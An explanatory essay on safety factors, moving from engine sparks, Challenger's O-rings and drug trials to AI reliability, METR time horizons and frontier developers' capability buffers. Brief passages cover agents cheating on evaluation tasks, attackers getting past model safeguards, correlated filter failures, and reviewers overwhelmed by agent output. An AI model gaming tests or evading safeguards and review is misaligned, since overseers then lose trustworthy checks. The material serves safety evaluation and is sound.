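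The fuel in an engine cylinder burns only if the spark has enough energy, and it then releases nearly the same energy however strong the spark was. The threshold is the lowest spark energy at which the engine delivers an acceptable output. The region around the threshold is a cliff, where a slight change in the spark makes the difference between full power and none, and the temperature or the richness of the fuel mixture can also affect the result.

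Engineers usually estimate the effect of an error by multiplying its size by the slope of the output. An engine stops when its spark falls below a certain strength, but above that threshold its power barely changes as the spark weakens. The slope there is close to zero, so the calculation predicts almost no effect even from a drop large enough to stop the engine. Because the engine's power doesn't show how close the spark is to the threshold, an engineer has to measure the spark itself and find the threshold separately.

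Suppose the threshold is 20 millijoules, the nominal spark is 50, and the manufacturer allows for an uncertainty U of 10. Eardley and colleagues define the margin M as what is left after subtracting the uncertainty:

M = nominal value − U − threshold = 50 − 10 − 20 = 20 millijoules

M/U is 2, and the nominal spark is 3U above the threshold. If 10 millijoules is the most a spark can fall below its nominal energy, any positive margin is enough. If it only describes the typical scatter, whether the margin is enough depends on the tails of the distribution. The table compares the normal distribution, with U as its standard deviation, and the Lorentzian, a bell-shaped curve with much fatter tails. A Lorentzian has no standard deviation, so U for it is half the curve's width at half its maximum height.

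| Nominal spark above the threshold | Chance of failure, normal | Chance of failure, Lorentzian |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × U | 16% | 25% |
| 3 × U | 0.1% | 10% |
| 5 × U | 1 in 3.5 million | 6% |

Increasing the margin from three units to five almost eliminates failures if the scatter is normal, but removes fewer than half of them if it is Lorentzian. In the Lorentzian case, reducing the failure rate to 0.1% would take a nominal spark of more than 2,000 millijoules. Real sparks do not follow an exact Lorentzian, but Eardley and colleagues interpret long tails as the chance that something is broken. Raising the nominal energy does little to make a dead spark plug fire. Aircraft engineers have made such failures rarer through redundancy and long experience as well as conservative design.

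The ratio M/U also depends on conventions. *Use of the QMU Methodology*, a chapter of an evaluation by the National Research Council, defines the margin without subtracting U, so the same engine has a margin of 30 and a ratio of 3. It also adds any uncertainty about the threshold to U, so if the threshold is uncertain by 5 millijoules, U becomes 15 and the ratio is 2 again. At the time, the laboratories had not agreed whether U should mean one standard deviation or two. *Ideas Underlying Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)* (Pilch, Trucano and Helton, 2006) advises against basing decisions on such ratios alone. A ratio does not show how the analysts arrived at U, or how much of U is variation between devices and how much is lack of knowledge.

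Whether a spare helps depends on whether the uncertainty comes from variation between devices or from doubt about their shared design. *Use of the QMU Methodology* gives an example in which devices vary and nine in ten work, so using two gives a 99% chance that at least one will work. If all the devices are alike and the engineers are 90% sure that the design works, adding a second device leaves the chance at 90%.

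Each of these calculations covers one threshold, and an engine has many, since valves have to open, gears mesh and the battery hold its charge. Eardley and colleagues called it "critical to identify all failure modes" and urged the laboratories to set up a formal process for finding every threshold. They accepted that high ratios for the known modes do not rule out one that everybody has missed. But they argued that "unknown unknowns" should not stall the work, because the designers collectively understood nearly everything in their designs at least qualitatively. The National Research Council later judged the method sound and valuable but found that the laboratories had still not identified all the thresholds and their margins. The council thought the laboratories could in principle certify a new design without a full test if it was close enough to tested ones, but they had no clear way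 to measure closeness and relied heavily on expert judgement.

Eardley and colleagues proposed checking the experts by counting how often past tests had surprised them. They informally estimated about 24 surprises in nearly 1,200 tests, or 2%. They thought this rate probably overstated the risk for well-tested designs, and some of the tests had deliberately explored uncertainties. Such a count is useful because it includes mistakes that no model covers. If experts are wrong even 1% of the time, a calculated failure probability of 0.1% accounts for only a small part of the risk.

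### O-rings and turbine blades

NASA managers put the chance of losing a Space Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. In January 1986 hot gas escaped through a joint in one of Challenger's solid-fuel rockets, and the Shuttle broke apart with seven people aboard. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the accident commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman examined how officials had persuaded themselves that the joint was safe.

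Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the space shuttle's solid rocket boosters. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded a ring to a depth of one-third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when engineers cut it a full radius deep, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman replied that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing, because the beam should not have cracked. Nobody had designed the O-rings to erode, so Feynman saw the erosion as a clue that something was wrong.

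The claimed factor of three is capacity divided by load. The capacity, one radius, came from an experiment, but the load was only the erosion seen on one flight. Erosion varied between flights and joints for reasons nobody understood, so there was no basis for assuming the next case would be less than three times as bad. Gas had also blown past some rings, so a ring could fail before the gas had eaten through it, and the factor of three did not cover that kind of failure.

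NASA also had a formula for erosion. Its analysts used reasonable physics to calculate the heat from the gas jet, then assumed that erosion varied as the 0.58 power of the heat, an exponent they got by fitting a line to data. By this formula, the heat would have to rise 6.6-fold to triple the erosion. But some of the data points lay at twice the fitted curve and others at half of it. Where the formula gave erosion of a third of the radius, the true figure could be two-thirds, and doubling the heat would then be enough to erode the full radius. Feynman had little objection to fitting such a curve, but he objected to believing its answer when the data were so scattered and nobody could predict the strength of the jet, which depended on holes in the joint's putty.

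Feynman found that the safety rules for the Shuttle's main engines had also weakened, although the engines worked properly on Challenger's last flight. NASA's original rule, which it seems to have taken from the Federal Aviation Administration, required two sample engines to each run without failure for twice the time NASA wanted to certify. Because mechanics kept replacing major parts, NASA began to apply the rule to components instead of whole engines. Then turbine blades in a fuel pump started to crack, the earliest by 1,375 seconds (converted to running time at full power), and NASA made that the limit for all such blades.

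Feynman argued that a factor of 2 should apply to the samples that fail soonest. The earliest crack in a turbine blade could have formed at any time after the previous inspection, at 1,100 seconds. Half of that is 550 seconds, well under half of the limit that NASA chose. Defenders of the limit pointed out that one turbine had run for 3,800 seconds without cracks, and half of that is 1,900. But two other turbines that had run at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them.

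NASA officials also changed the definition of failure. The FAA counted a crack as a failure, but NASA officials now counted only a broken blade, and by that standard no engine had failed. They argued that cracks grow slowly enough for inspectors to find them between flights. Feynman conceded that this might be true, since three engines had run for about 3,000 seconds with cracked blades and none had broken. The FAA was considering whether to count the time a crack takes to grow, but only after careful analysis with known models, within the range of experience and for thoroughly tested materials. The Shuttle engine met none of these conditions. NASA officials lacked the knowledge that could have justified the extra running time, so they were assuming a margin they had not measured.

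Feynman thought that the way NASA developed the Shuttle's main engine made it hard to learn the limits of its parts. Builders of aircraft engines usually test the materials first, then the parts, then the complete engine, so they learn each part's limits early. NASA put the Shuttle engine together all at once, so engineers had to run whole engines to find out why blades cracked, which was slow and extremely expensive.

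The appendix also contains evidence that people can judge reliability with little theory. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of earlier solid-fuel rockets, or 1 in 24. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature rockets, and that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100. This count required no theory of O-rings, and it was far closer than the managers' figure to the actual rate of Shuttle losses, which Eardley and colleagues put at between 1 and 2%. Feynman also praised the flight software, which NASA judged solely by its performance in tests by an independent and deliberately adversarial group. But programmers had checked every new line of code before those tests, so the tests did not replace an understanding of the program.

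### Five conditions for a margin without microscopic knowledge

A safety factor supports an inference. Engineers test some specimens to find their capacity, divide it by the factor, and conclude that other specimens will survive in use. The test result alone does not justify the conclusion. The engineers also need five things to be true:

1. They know the failure mode. Otherwise they may measure capacity for the wrong kind of load.
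2. The quantity they measure tracks the distance from failure. Otherwise a good reading may come from a system that is about to fail.
3. The specimens they test represent those in use. Otherwise the measured capacity belongs to something else.
4. They can bound the load independently, without relying on the fact that nothing has failed so far. Otherwise they have nothing to compare the capacity with.
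5. Behaviour changes gradually beyond the tested range. Otherwise a small step outside the range can remove the whole margin.

None of these conditions requires microscopic knowledge, such as a theory of atoms or of the chemistry inside a cell. A wire rope under a steady pull meets all five. It fails by breaking, and the pull on it shows how close it is to breaking. The manufacturer can break samples from the same production run, a weight limit caps the load, and a slightly more worn rope is only slightly weaker.

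The failure mode is the hardest condition to confirm, because no test can prove that a list of modes is complete. The designers of the Tacoma Narrows bridge, for example, had no reason to test for a mode they did not know about. The best evidence that a list is complete is usually a long history of similar systems, in which most of the failure modes have already occurred. A new kind of system has no such history, so its designers depend more on theory to find the modes in advance.

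Engineers can check the second condition by testing specimens until they fail and seeing whether the measured quantity gave any warning. Spark energy would pass this check, but engine power would not. The depth of erosion in an O-ring tracked one failure mode but did not measure the gas that blew past the ring.

Whether specimens are representative depends on which differences matter, and partial knowledge can mislead. The developer of TGN1412 had a mechanistic reason to trust tests in monkeys, since the antibody bound to their receptor as it did to the human one. That was true, but monkeys and humans also differ in which cells keep the receptor, and this seems to be the difference that mattered.

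Food additives meet the fourth condition fairly well, because regulators can limit how much of an additive goes into food and survey how much people eat. The O-rings met it poorly, because the only evidence about the load was what earlier flights had survived.

A known cliff does not violate the fifth condition, because engineers can measure their margin from its edge, as they do with the spark. The danger is a cliff in an untested region. Toxicologists accept some of this danger when they extrapolate from 4 mg/kg in rats to 0.04 mg/kg in people, because few studies include doses that low.

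A larger factor can make up for a condition that nearly holds. For example, if people are 15 times as sensitive as rats instead of the assumed 10, a total factor of 100 still leaves some room for differences among people. But a larger factor cannot make up for a test species that lacks the reaction altogether, or for a load with no known limit. Engineers can find out whether a condition holds by understanding the mechanism, studying records of past failures, or testing to destruction. Understanding the mechanism matters most where failures are too rare or too damaging to study directly. Whether anyone can establish the five conditions for an AI model is a separate question.

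When engineers or investigators cannot confirm a condition, they can limit the damage by exposing few people at first. In the TGN1412 trial, the investigators did not wait long enough between volunteers, and the first was already reacting when they infused the sixth. If they had waited to see how the first volunteer responded, the mistake about monkeys would probably have injured one person instead of six.

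## What load, capacity and margin could mean for an AI system

Anyone who wants a safety factor for an AI model first has to decide what the load is, what bears it and what counts as failure. A rope under a steady pull has one load and one way to fail, but people use a single AI model to write software, answer medical questions and look for security holes, and it can fail differently in each job.

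### Early proposals

In a 2002 talk, the computer scientist David Patterson compared his field with bridge building. A quarter of the iron truss railway bridges of the 1800s had failed, and engineers now design for three to six times the calculated load. Patterson asked what computing's version of that margin was. The answer isn't obvious, because extra memory or a faster processor lets a computer handle more traffic but doesn't protect against a wrong instruction in its program.

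Kush Varshney offered an answer for machine learning in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016). He developed it with Homa Alemzadeh in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, which appeared as a preprint in 2016 and in a journal in 2017. They use the term "safety reserves" for both the multiplicative safety factor and the additive safety margin. Suppose a hospital trains a program on patients in one city to predict who will need intensive care, and then uses it in another city. Nobody knows in advance how the new patients differ from the old ones, so Varshney and Alemzadeh represent the unknown difference by a symbol, θ. For each possible θ, the designer compares two error rates:

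- R(h, θ), the error rate of the program h that the hospital actually uses
- R*(θ), the lowest error rate anyone could have achieved by knowing θ beforehand

If the program is wrong for 6% of patients and the best possible program would be wrong for 4%, the ratio is 1.5 and the difference is two percentage points. The designer chooses the program that minimizes the worst ratio, or the worst difference, over all values of θ.

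Unlike with a structural safety factor, a higher ratio is worse here, because 1.5 means 50% more errors than necessary. The method therefore limits how far performance falls short but adds no spare capacity. It also protects only against the values of θ that someone has thought to include. Varshney and Alemzadeh suggest a similar factor for fairness, under which the risk of harm to members of a protected group may be at most a set multiple of other people's risk.

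A program that makes one kind of prediction has a measurable error rate, but a general-purpose model has no single error rate. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) describe how developers of general-purpose models came to work differently from safety engineers, who assess a product where people will use it. For example, a humanoid robot needs a limit on its grip in a care home, while in a factory its most important control may be a way to switch it off before maintenance. AI developers mostly assess a model's abilities before anyone knows its application. McDermid and colleagues argue that nobody can assess the risk of an ability such as acting autonomously without knowing the application. If they are right, a model cannot have one safety factor for all its applications, just as a beam cannot have one factor for all its failure modes.

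### Four candidate mappings

Load and capacity have at least four plausible meanings for a general-purpose model.

| Load | What bears it | Failure | What testers would measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | The developer's safeguards | Serious harm happens in spite of the safeguards | What the model can do with its safeguards off, and how well they hold when experts attack them |
| Attack effort or unusual input | The model's good behaviour | The model does something its developer trained it not to do | The hours or attempts an attacker needs, or how far an input lies from ordinary ones |
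| Task length | The agent's reliability | The agent does not complete the task correctly | Success rates on tasks of different lengths |
| Volume of output | Human review | A harmful mistake gets past the reviewers | Output per day, and how much of it reviewers can check properly |

A model that can explain how to make a dangerous virus puts more load on the filter that blocks such answers than a model that can't, because a gap in the filter would let through something worse. Google DeepMind defines "critical capability levels" at which a model may pose heightened risk unless the developer adds protection. Testers can estimate the load by testing the model with its safeguards off, and the capacity by paying experts to try to get past them. But developers can't subtract a score on a biology test from hours of expert effort to get a margin. They therefore tend to state the margin on the capability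 scale alone, by choosing a level that each set of safeguards is supposed to withstand.

Several safeguards in a row are stronger than one only if they fail separately. Suppose three filters each stop 99% of harmful requests. One harmful request in a million gets through if their mistakes are unrelated, but one in a hundred does if the same odd wording fools all three. When safeguards fail together like this, safety engineers call it a common mode failure, and McDermid and colleagues suggest using the concept to judge how strong AI safeguards are.

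For attacks, load and capacity can both be measured in hours of effort. If skilled testers need 40 hours to make a model misbehave, and the attackers the developer is worried about would give up after 10, the safety factor is 4. But capacity can drop suddenly, because once someone publishes a working attack, others can copy it in minutes. Attackers, unlike snow on a roof, also seek out the weakest point, so a model's average behaviour is a poor guide to its capacity. There is no agreed unit for unusual inputs sent without bad intent, such as a medical question in a rare dialect.

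An agent's output is easy to count. OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that its researchers often run several coding agents at once, contribute code faster and run more experiments, while people still judge which results to pursue. Suppose a team of reviewers can properly check 100 changes in an eight-hour day. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, where changes arrive at random and take a random time to check, the average time from arrival to approval is 1 ÷ (capacity − load) working days. When 80 changes arrive each day, that is 1/20 of a day, or 24 minutes. It rises to 96 minutes at 95 changes and a full working day at 99, so delays grow sharply just before load reaches capacity.

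Real reviewers facing such a backlog would probably start to skim. The queue would stay short while more mistakes got through, so a manager who watched only the queue would miss the failure. To measure capacity, the manager could plant known mistakes in the work and see how many the reviewers catch at different speeds.

The model is the structure when the load is an attack or a long task, but it supplies the load when the concern is dangerous capability or the volume of output. The same measurement can therefore count as both capacity and load. An agent that can complete longer tasks has more capacity as an assistant, but it also puts more load on the safeguards meant to contain it. A pessimistic estimate is low for capacity and high for load, so an evaluator who wants to calculate both margins from one test needs a low and a high estimate of the same ability.

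### The problem of units

A safety factor needs a scale on which ratios are meaningful. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) reviews the common measures of AI ability and finds that none provides such a scale for general ability.

Most evaluations produce a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks. A model that scores 20% isn't necessarily twice as capable as one that scores 10%. Lewis gives the example of a maths test on which one person gets six out of ten questions right and another gets four. The first is probably better at maths, but it would be absurd to call them 50% better. A score of zero doesn't mean a complete lack of ability either, since the benchmark may contain only hard questions. Scores can usually still rank models, so a developer can say that one model is more capable than another or that a model is below some threshold, but a ranking alone doesn't show how far below.

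More elaborate measures have the same weakness. Testers can rate AI models the way chess players are rated, with ratings that convert into odds of winning. Odds have a true zero and meaningful ratios, but a model with 1,000 to 1 odds of beating another in a coding contest is not in any useful sense a thousand times better at coding. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index. The first version gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 2.7 and the present version gives it 150, only because Epoch changed the units. The gaps between models on the index also depend on the curve Epoch assumes between ability and benchmark score.

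Effective compute, the amount of computation used in training adjusted for better algorithms, looks more promising. If a developer trains a model with 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, using algorithms three times as efficient as a reference method, the effective compute is 3 × 10²⁵. This scale has a true zero, so ratios on it are meaningful, which is why developers have used it to set safety buffers. However, it measures what goes into a model, not what the model can do. Doubling effective compute might improve one skill slightly and another greatly. In the same way, the tonnage of steel in a bridge gives some indication of its strength, but isn't enough to calculate a safety factor. The adjustment for algorithms also depends on a measure of performance, which reintroduces the problem of units.

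Time horizons measure an AI agent's ability by the length of task it can complete, in minutes or hours of human work. A task that takes twice as long may not be twice as hard. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a flexible curve to results from 228 tasks and 26 AI models to see how difficulty for the models rises with human time. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes and rose steadily elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

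Lewis points out that if ability were proportional to the horizon, AI would have progressed more in the few months between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 than in its whole earlier history, because the horizon rose from about 5 hours to about 12. Task lengths also don't add up the way weights do. Two 10-kilogram weights make a 20-kilogram load, but a thousand separate one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them at the same time.

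A safety factor on a time horizon is therefore a poor measure of how much more capable a model would have to become to be dangerous. It is better suited to estimating how reliably an agent will do a job, because that only requires knowing how the success rate falls as tasks of a given kind get longer.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, by Kwa and colleagues (2025). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure:

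1. METR pays skilled people to do each task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times, which a single very slow person affects less than an ordinary average. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. An agent attempts each task six times. Software scores the attempts, and people check suspicious ones for cheating.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from 100% to 0%, to the success rate plotted against the logarithm of the human time.
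4. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it passes through 80%.

Both horizons are measured by how long the tasks take people. An agent usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have clear instructions and require no prior knowledge of the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a capable newcomer two hours.

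The table gives METR's figures for four models. The Claude 3.7 Sonnet figures appear in Ord (2025), *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, and the figures for the two OpenAI models appear in a forum thread by tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) | 59 min | 15 min | 3.9 |
| o3 (April 2025) | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 4.6 |
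| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026, first estimate) | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 13.8 |

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, after METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake in March 2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives Opus 4.5 an estimate of 4.9 hours, with a narrower interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours. The interval widened because the newer model succeeded at most of METR's tasks. A manager deciding how long a job to entrust to Opus 4.6 should start from the lower bound of 5.3 hours, while a safety team worried about what the model could do on its own should start from the upper bound of 66 hours.

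METR warned in May that its task suite could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. The suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR (2026) reports that people had been timed on only five of them. In November, METR published new measurements with longer tasks in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), the strongest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. From 2019 to early 2025, it doubled about every seven months.

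The trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in human completion times. Every variation changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, up or down, which could cancel a safety factor of 2.

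A time horizon also applies to only one kind of task. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and using a computer through its screen. Horizons grew at similar rates in these areas but differed in length, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI's agents complete 46% of the research tasks its staff give them that would take a person two to four hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours on everyday research, compared with a week on METR's tasks.

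The gap is wider at higher reliability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares company data with horizons that forecasters extrapolate from benchmarks. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizon is 33 times the one in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times the one in Google's. Some delegated tasks may be impossible for anyone, which would explain part of the difference but probably not a factor of 33.

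### From 50% to 99% reliability

Few people would let an agent work without review if it failed half the time, or even one time in five. Estimating the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time requires extending the success curve beyond the range METR reports, and the estimate depends on the curve's shape.

Ord proposed the simplest shape, which assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work a task contains, however far it has already got. Engineers call this chance the hazard rate. Under this assumption, an agent has a half-life, as a radioactive atom does, and its half-life equals its 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-hour task.

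If the hazard rate is λ, the success rate on a task of length t is e^(−λt). Setting this to one half at the 50% horizon gives λ = ln 2 ÷ (50% horizon). The length at which the success rate is p is then

length = 50% horizon × ln(1/p) ÷ ln 2

The multiplier is 0.32 for p = 0.8 and 0.0145, or 1/69, for p = 0.99. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would therefore be 99% reliable only on tasks that take under nine minutes.

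METR's logistic curve gives a different answer. Its formula is

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (length ÷ 50% horizon)^b)

where b sets how steeply success falls. Solving for the length gives the 50% horizon divided by (p ÷ (1 − p))^(1/b). For 80% success, p ÷ (1 − p) is 4, and for 99% it is 99. An 80% horizon of one fifth of the 50% horizon, which is about right for the 2025 models in the table, means that 4^(1/b) = 5, so 1/b is 1.16. The 99% horizon is then shorter than the 50% horizon by a factor of 99^1.16, or about 207. With the ratio of 13.8 from the first estimate for Opus 4.6, the factor would be about 6,000, and a 50% horizon of 14 and a half hours would shrink to nine seconds.

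A third candidate is the Weibull curve, in which the hazard can rise or fall steadily as a task goes on. The next table applies all three curves to an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours. The logistic and Weibull curves both also have an 80% horizon of two hours.

| Success rate | Constant hazard | Logistic | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 h | 10 h | 10 h |
| 80% | 3.2 h | 2 h | 2 h |
| 90% | 1.5 h | 47 min | 41 min |
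| 99% | 8.7 min | 2.9 min | 1.5 min |
| 99.9% | 52 s | 12 s | 3 s |

At 90% the logistic and Weibull curves are so close that a test could hardly separate them. At 99% they differ by a factor of 2, and at 99.9% by more than 3. Curves fitted separately to all of METR's data can diverge further. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), cites a Weibull fit whose 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic one, although the logistic curve fits the data only slightly better. He calls such horizons "deeply uncertain". Structural engineers face the same distribution arbitrariness, but here it starts at a failure rate of one in a hundred, which would clearly be unsafe for a beam.

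The table also shows how little protection a familiar safety factor gives an AI agent. A ten-hour agent on a two-hour task has a factor of 5, like the wire rope, but fails one time in five because its capacity varies so much. If we read the logistic curve as a distribution of capacity, one standard deviation multiplies or divides the agent's capacity by about 8, whereas even timber strength varies by only about 20%. To reach one failure in 14,000, the Eurocode's target for ordinary buildings over 50 years, the agent would need a factor of about 65,000 on each task, which would limit it to tasks that take a human about half a second.

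### Why shorter tasks still fail

In a 2026 article, Ord withdrew the constant-hazard assumption. Weibull curves fitted to METR's data showed the hazard falling with task length for every model, and he concluded that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the curves cannot support this conclusion. Suppose each task has a constant hazard, but some tasks are much harder per minute than others. Agents tend to fail the hard ones early, so the long tasks on which they still succeed are mostly easy ones, and the average hazard appears to fall even though it is constant within every task. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

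If each task had a constant hazard, the task length at which four runs of the same task all succeed half the time would be a quarter of the 50% horizon for a single run, even if the hazard differed between tasks. Zhao quotes an estimate by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría that it is only about 2.3 times shorter, so runs of the same task succeed or fail together more often than they would under a constant hazard. Either the hazard rises within a task, perhaps because early mistakes compound, or longer tasks are harder for an agent than the time people take on them suggests. Zhao's own intervals rule out a falling hazard for the five strongest models in METR's older data, under assumptions that can't be tested with that data. In the newer data, the result depends on how METR got the human times. When Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on, the result was unclear for all ten of the strongest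 models.

In METR's description of GPT-5, repeated runs on the same task often had the same result. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its overall success rate was near 50%, but success depended mostly on the task rather than on chance. If such an agent could retry once after a failure, and each attempt at a mixed task had a 50% chance of success, its success rate would rise from 50% to 58%. It would rise to 75% if attempts at every task had a 50% chance of success.

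This affects how much margin shorter tasks can provide. If an agent fails by chance at some rate per minute, and the risk is already small, halving the task's length roughly halves the risk. If the agent lacks a skill, such as reading a particular file format, it may fail every time on a two-minute task that needs that skill. A long tail of failures on short tasks may be mostly such cases, and the logistic curve would describe how common they are without identifying any of them.

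It is safer to test an agent at the reliability the job needs, on tasks of the kind and length it will do, than to divide a 50% horizon by 69 or 207. Evaluators can do this more easily than the engineers who need centuries of snow records, because short tasks are quick to run and an agent can attempt thousands. METR nevertheless publishes no 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more very short tasks, which are hard to design and hard to time people on, and the result would be sensitive to faults in the tasks. For example, a perfect agent would score 99% if the scoring program rejected correct answers on one task in a hundred.

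## Margins on dangerous capabilities

When the concern is what a model could help someone do, the model's capability is the load, and the developer's safeguards have to bear it. Developers of frontier models, the most capable at the time, name abilities that would be dangerous, such as helping a beginner make a biological weapon, and plan to act before their models have them. The safety buffer is the gap between the capability level that triggers action and the level they judge dangerous.

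### How a safety buffer works

The basic scheme has four steps:

1. The developer defines a dangerous capability level.
2. It sets an alert level some way below that.
3. It tests its models often enough that none can go from below the alert level to the dangerous level between two tests.
4. When a model reaches the alert level, the developer strengthens its safeguards or stops training before the gap closes.

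The tests range from quizzes to rehearsals of an attack. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body, describes a trial in which beginners simulate the main steps in making a weapon, some with the model's help and some without. The difference between the two groups' success rates measures how much the model helps. Such trials are slow, so developers often start with quicker automated tests and run the trials only if those tests show warning signs.

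The second step is difficult because the developer has to know how quickly scores rise with effective compute. Suppose a developer judges a model dangerous once it succeeds on 50% of a set of tasks, and wants an alert at one sixth of the effective compute that would produce such a model. Sixfold is about 2.6 doublings, so the alert belongs at a score of 24% if each doubling adds 10 percentage points, and at 11% if each adds 15. The developer can estimate the slope from smaller models, but has to assume that it stays the same up to a level that no model has reached.

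### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company said it would test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute, and also every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It aimed for a sixfold buffer, larger than the fourfold testing interval, so that training could continue safely during testing.

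Suppose the tests trigger at 1 unit of effective compute and danger begins at 6. In the worst case, a model passes a test just below 1 unit and the next test comes at almost 4. If a steady training run takes 30 days to go from 1 unit to 4, it takes another 20 to reach 6, so the testers have about 20 days to get their result.

If a model triggered a test before stronger safeguards were ready, Anthropic committed to pausing training. It could resume once the safeguards were in place, or once it had shown that the test was too cautious and written a new one. Replacing a test is reasonable if it was badly designed. But NASA officials also thought the rule on cracked turbine blades was too cautious, so much depends on who decides that a test is too cautious and on what evidence.

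Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024. It kept the fourfold interval, lengthened the calendar interval from three months to six, and replaced preset tests with a requirement to argue that each model was sufficiently far from the dangerous levels. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic thought the science of evaluation was too immature to predict the precise buffer a model needed, and had found that specific methods soon went out of date. The three-month deadline had also led its teams to test often at the expense of testing well.

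Anthropic (2026) admits in its public record of changes to the policy that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish a sixfold buffer, and had relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal while models' abilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions later.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards. It could no longer rule out that the model could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, though it had not established this. Eight days earlier, it had narrowed the security standard for those safeguards so that they no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the model. Anthropic argued that the weapons threat came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the filters, and that a few thieves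 would add little to it. That may be right, but Anthropic still reduced the capacity it required of its safeguards shortly before putting them under load.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, has no numerical buffer and no testing interval measured in effective compute. Anthropic instead publishes a Risk Report every three to six months arguing that the remaining risk is justified. The policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, because a careful developer that pauses alone may let less careful ones set the pace. Anthropic commits to delaying a highly capable model only in certain situations, for instance when it clearly leads its competitors and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

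Three smaller revisions had followed by the end of May 2026. One clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, and none restored a numerical buffer. The weaker commitment to pause may matter more than the missing buffer, since an early alert protects people only if the developer acts differently in response.

### Alert thresholds at Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind also gave numbers in the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024), which aimed to test its models after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. A sixfold interval would have used up Anthropic's entire buffer. The 2025 versions of the framework give no multiple. They define an alert threshold for each set of early warning tests, which marks the point where a model might reach a critical capability level before the next round of testing.

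Under this definition, the gap has to widen if tests become less frequent or progress speeds up. If scores rise by 4 points a month, the alert must be set at least 12 points below the critical level when tests are three months apart, and at least 24 points below when they are six months apart. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 (2025) describes such an alert. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks without reaching the critical level. Google DeepMind thought a revised model might reach that level within months, so the company sped up its work on safeguards.

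In its first *Preparedness Framework* (2023), OpenAI planned to test after every doubling of effective compute. The 2025 version defines two levels of dangerous capability, "High" and "Critical". A model that reaches an indicator threshold on automated tests may go on to slower tests by experts before a staff committee advises on its level. Reaching the threshold means that the model may already be at a dangerous level, so the threshold does not provide a separate early warning.

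OpenAI's margin lies mostly in how it treats doubtful cases. The *ChatGPT agent System Card* (2025) states that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI still applied the safeguards for a High-capability model as a precaution, much as Anthropic had done with Opus 4.

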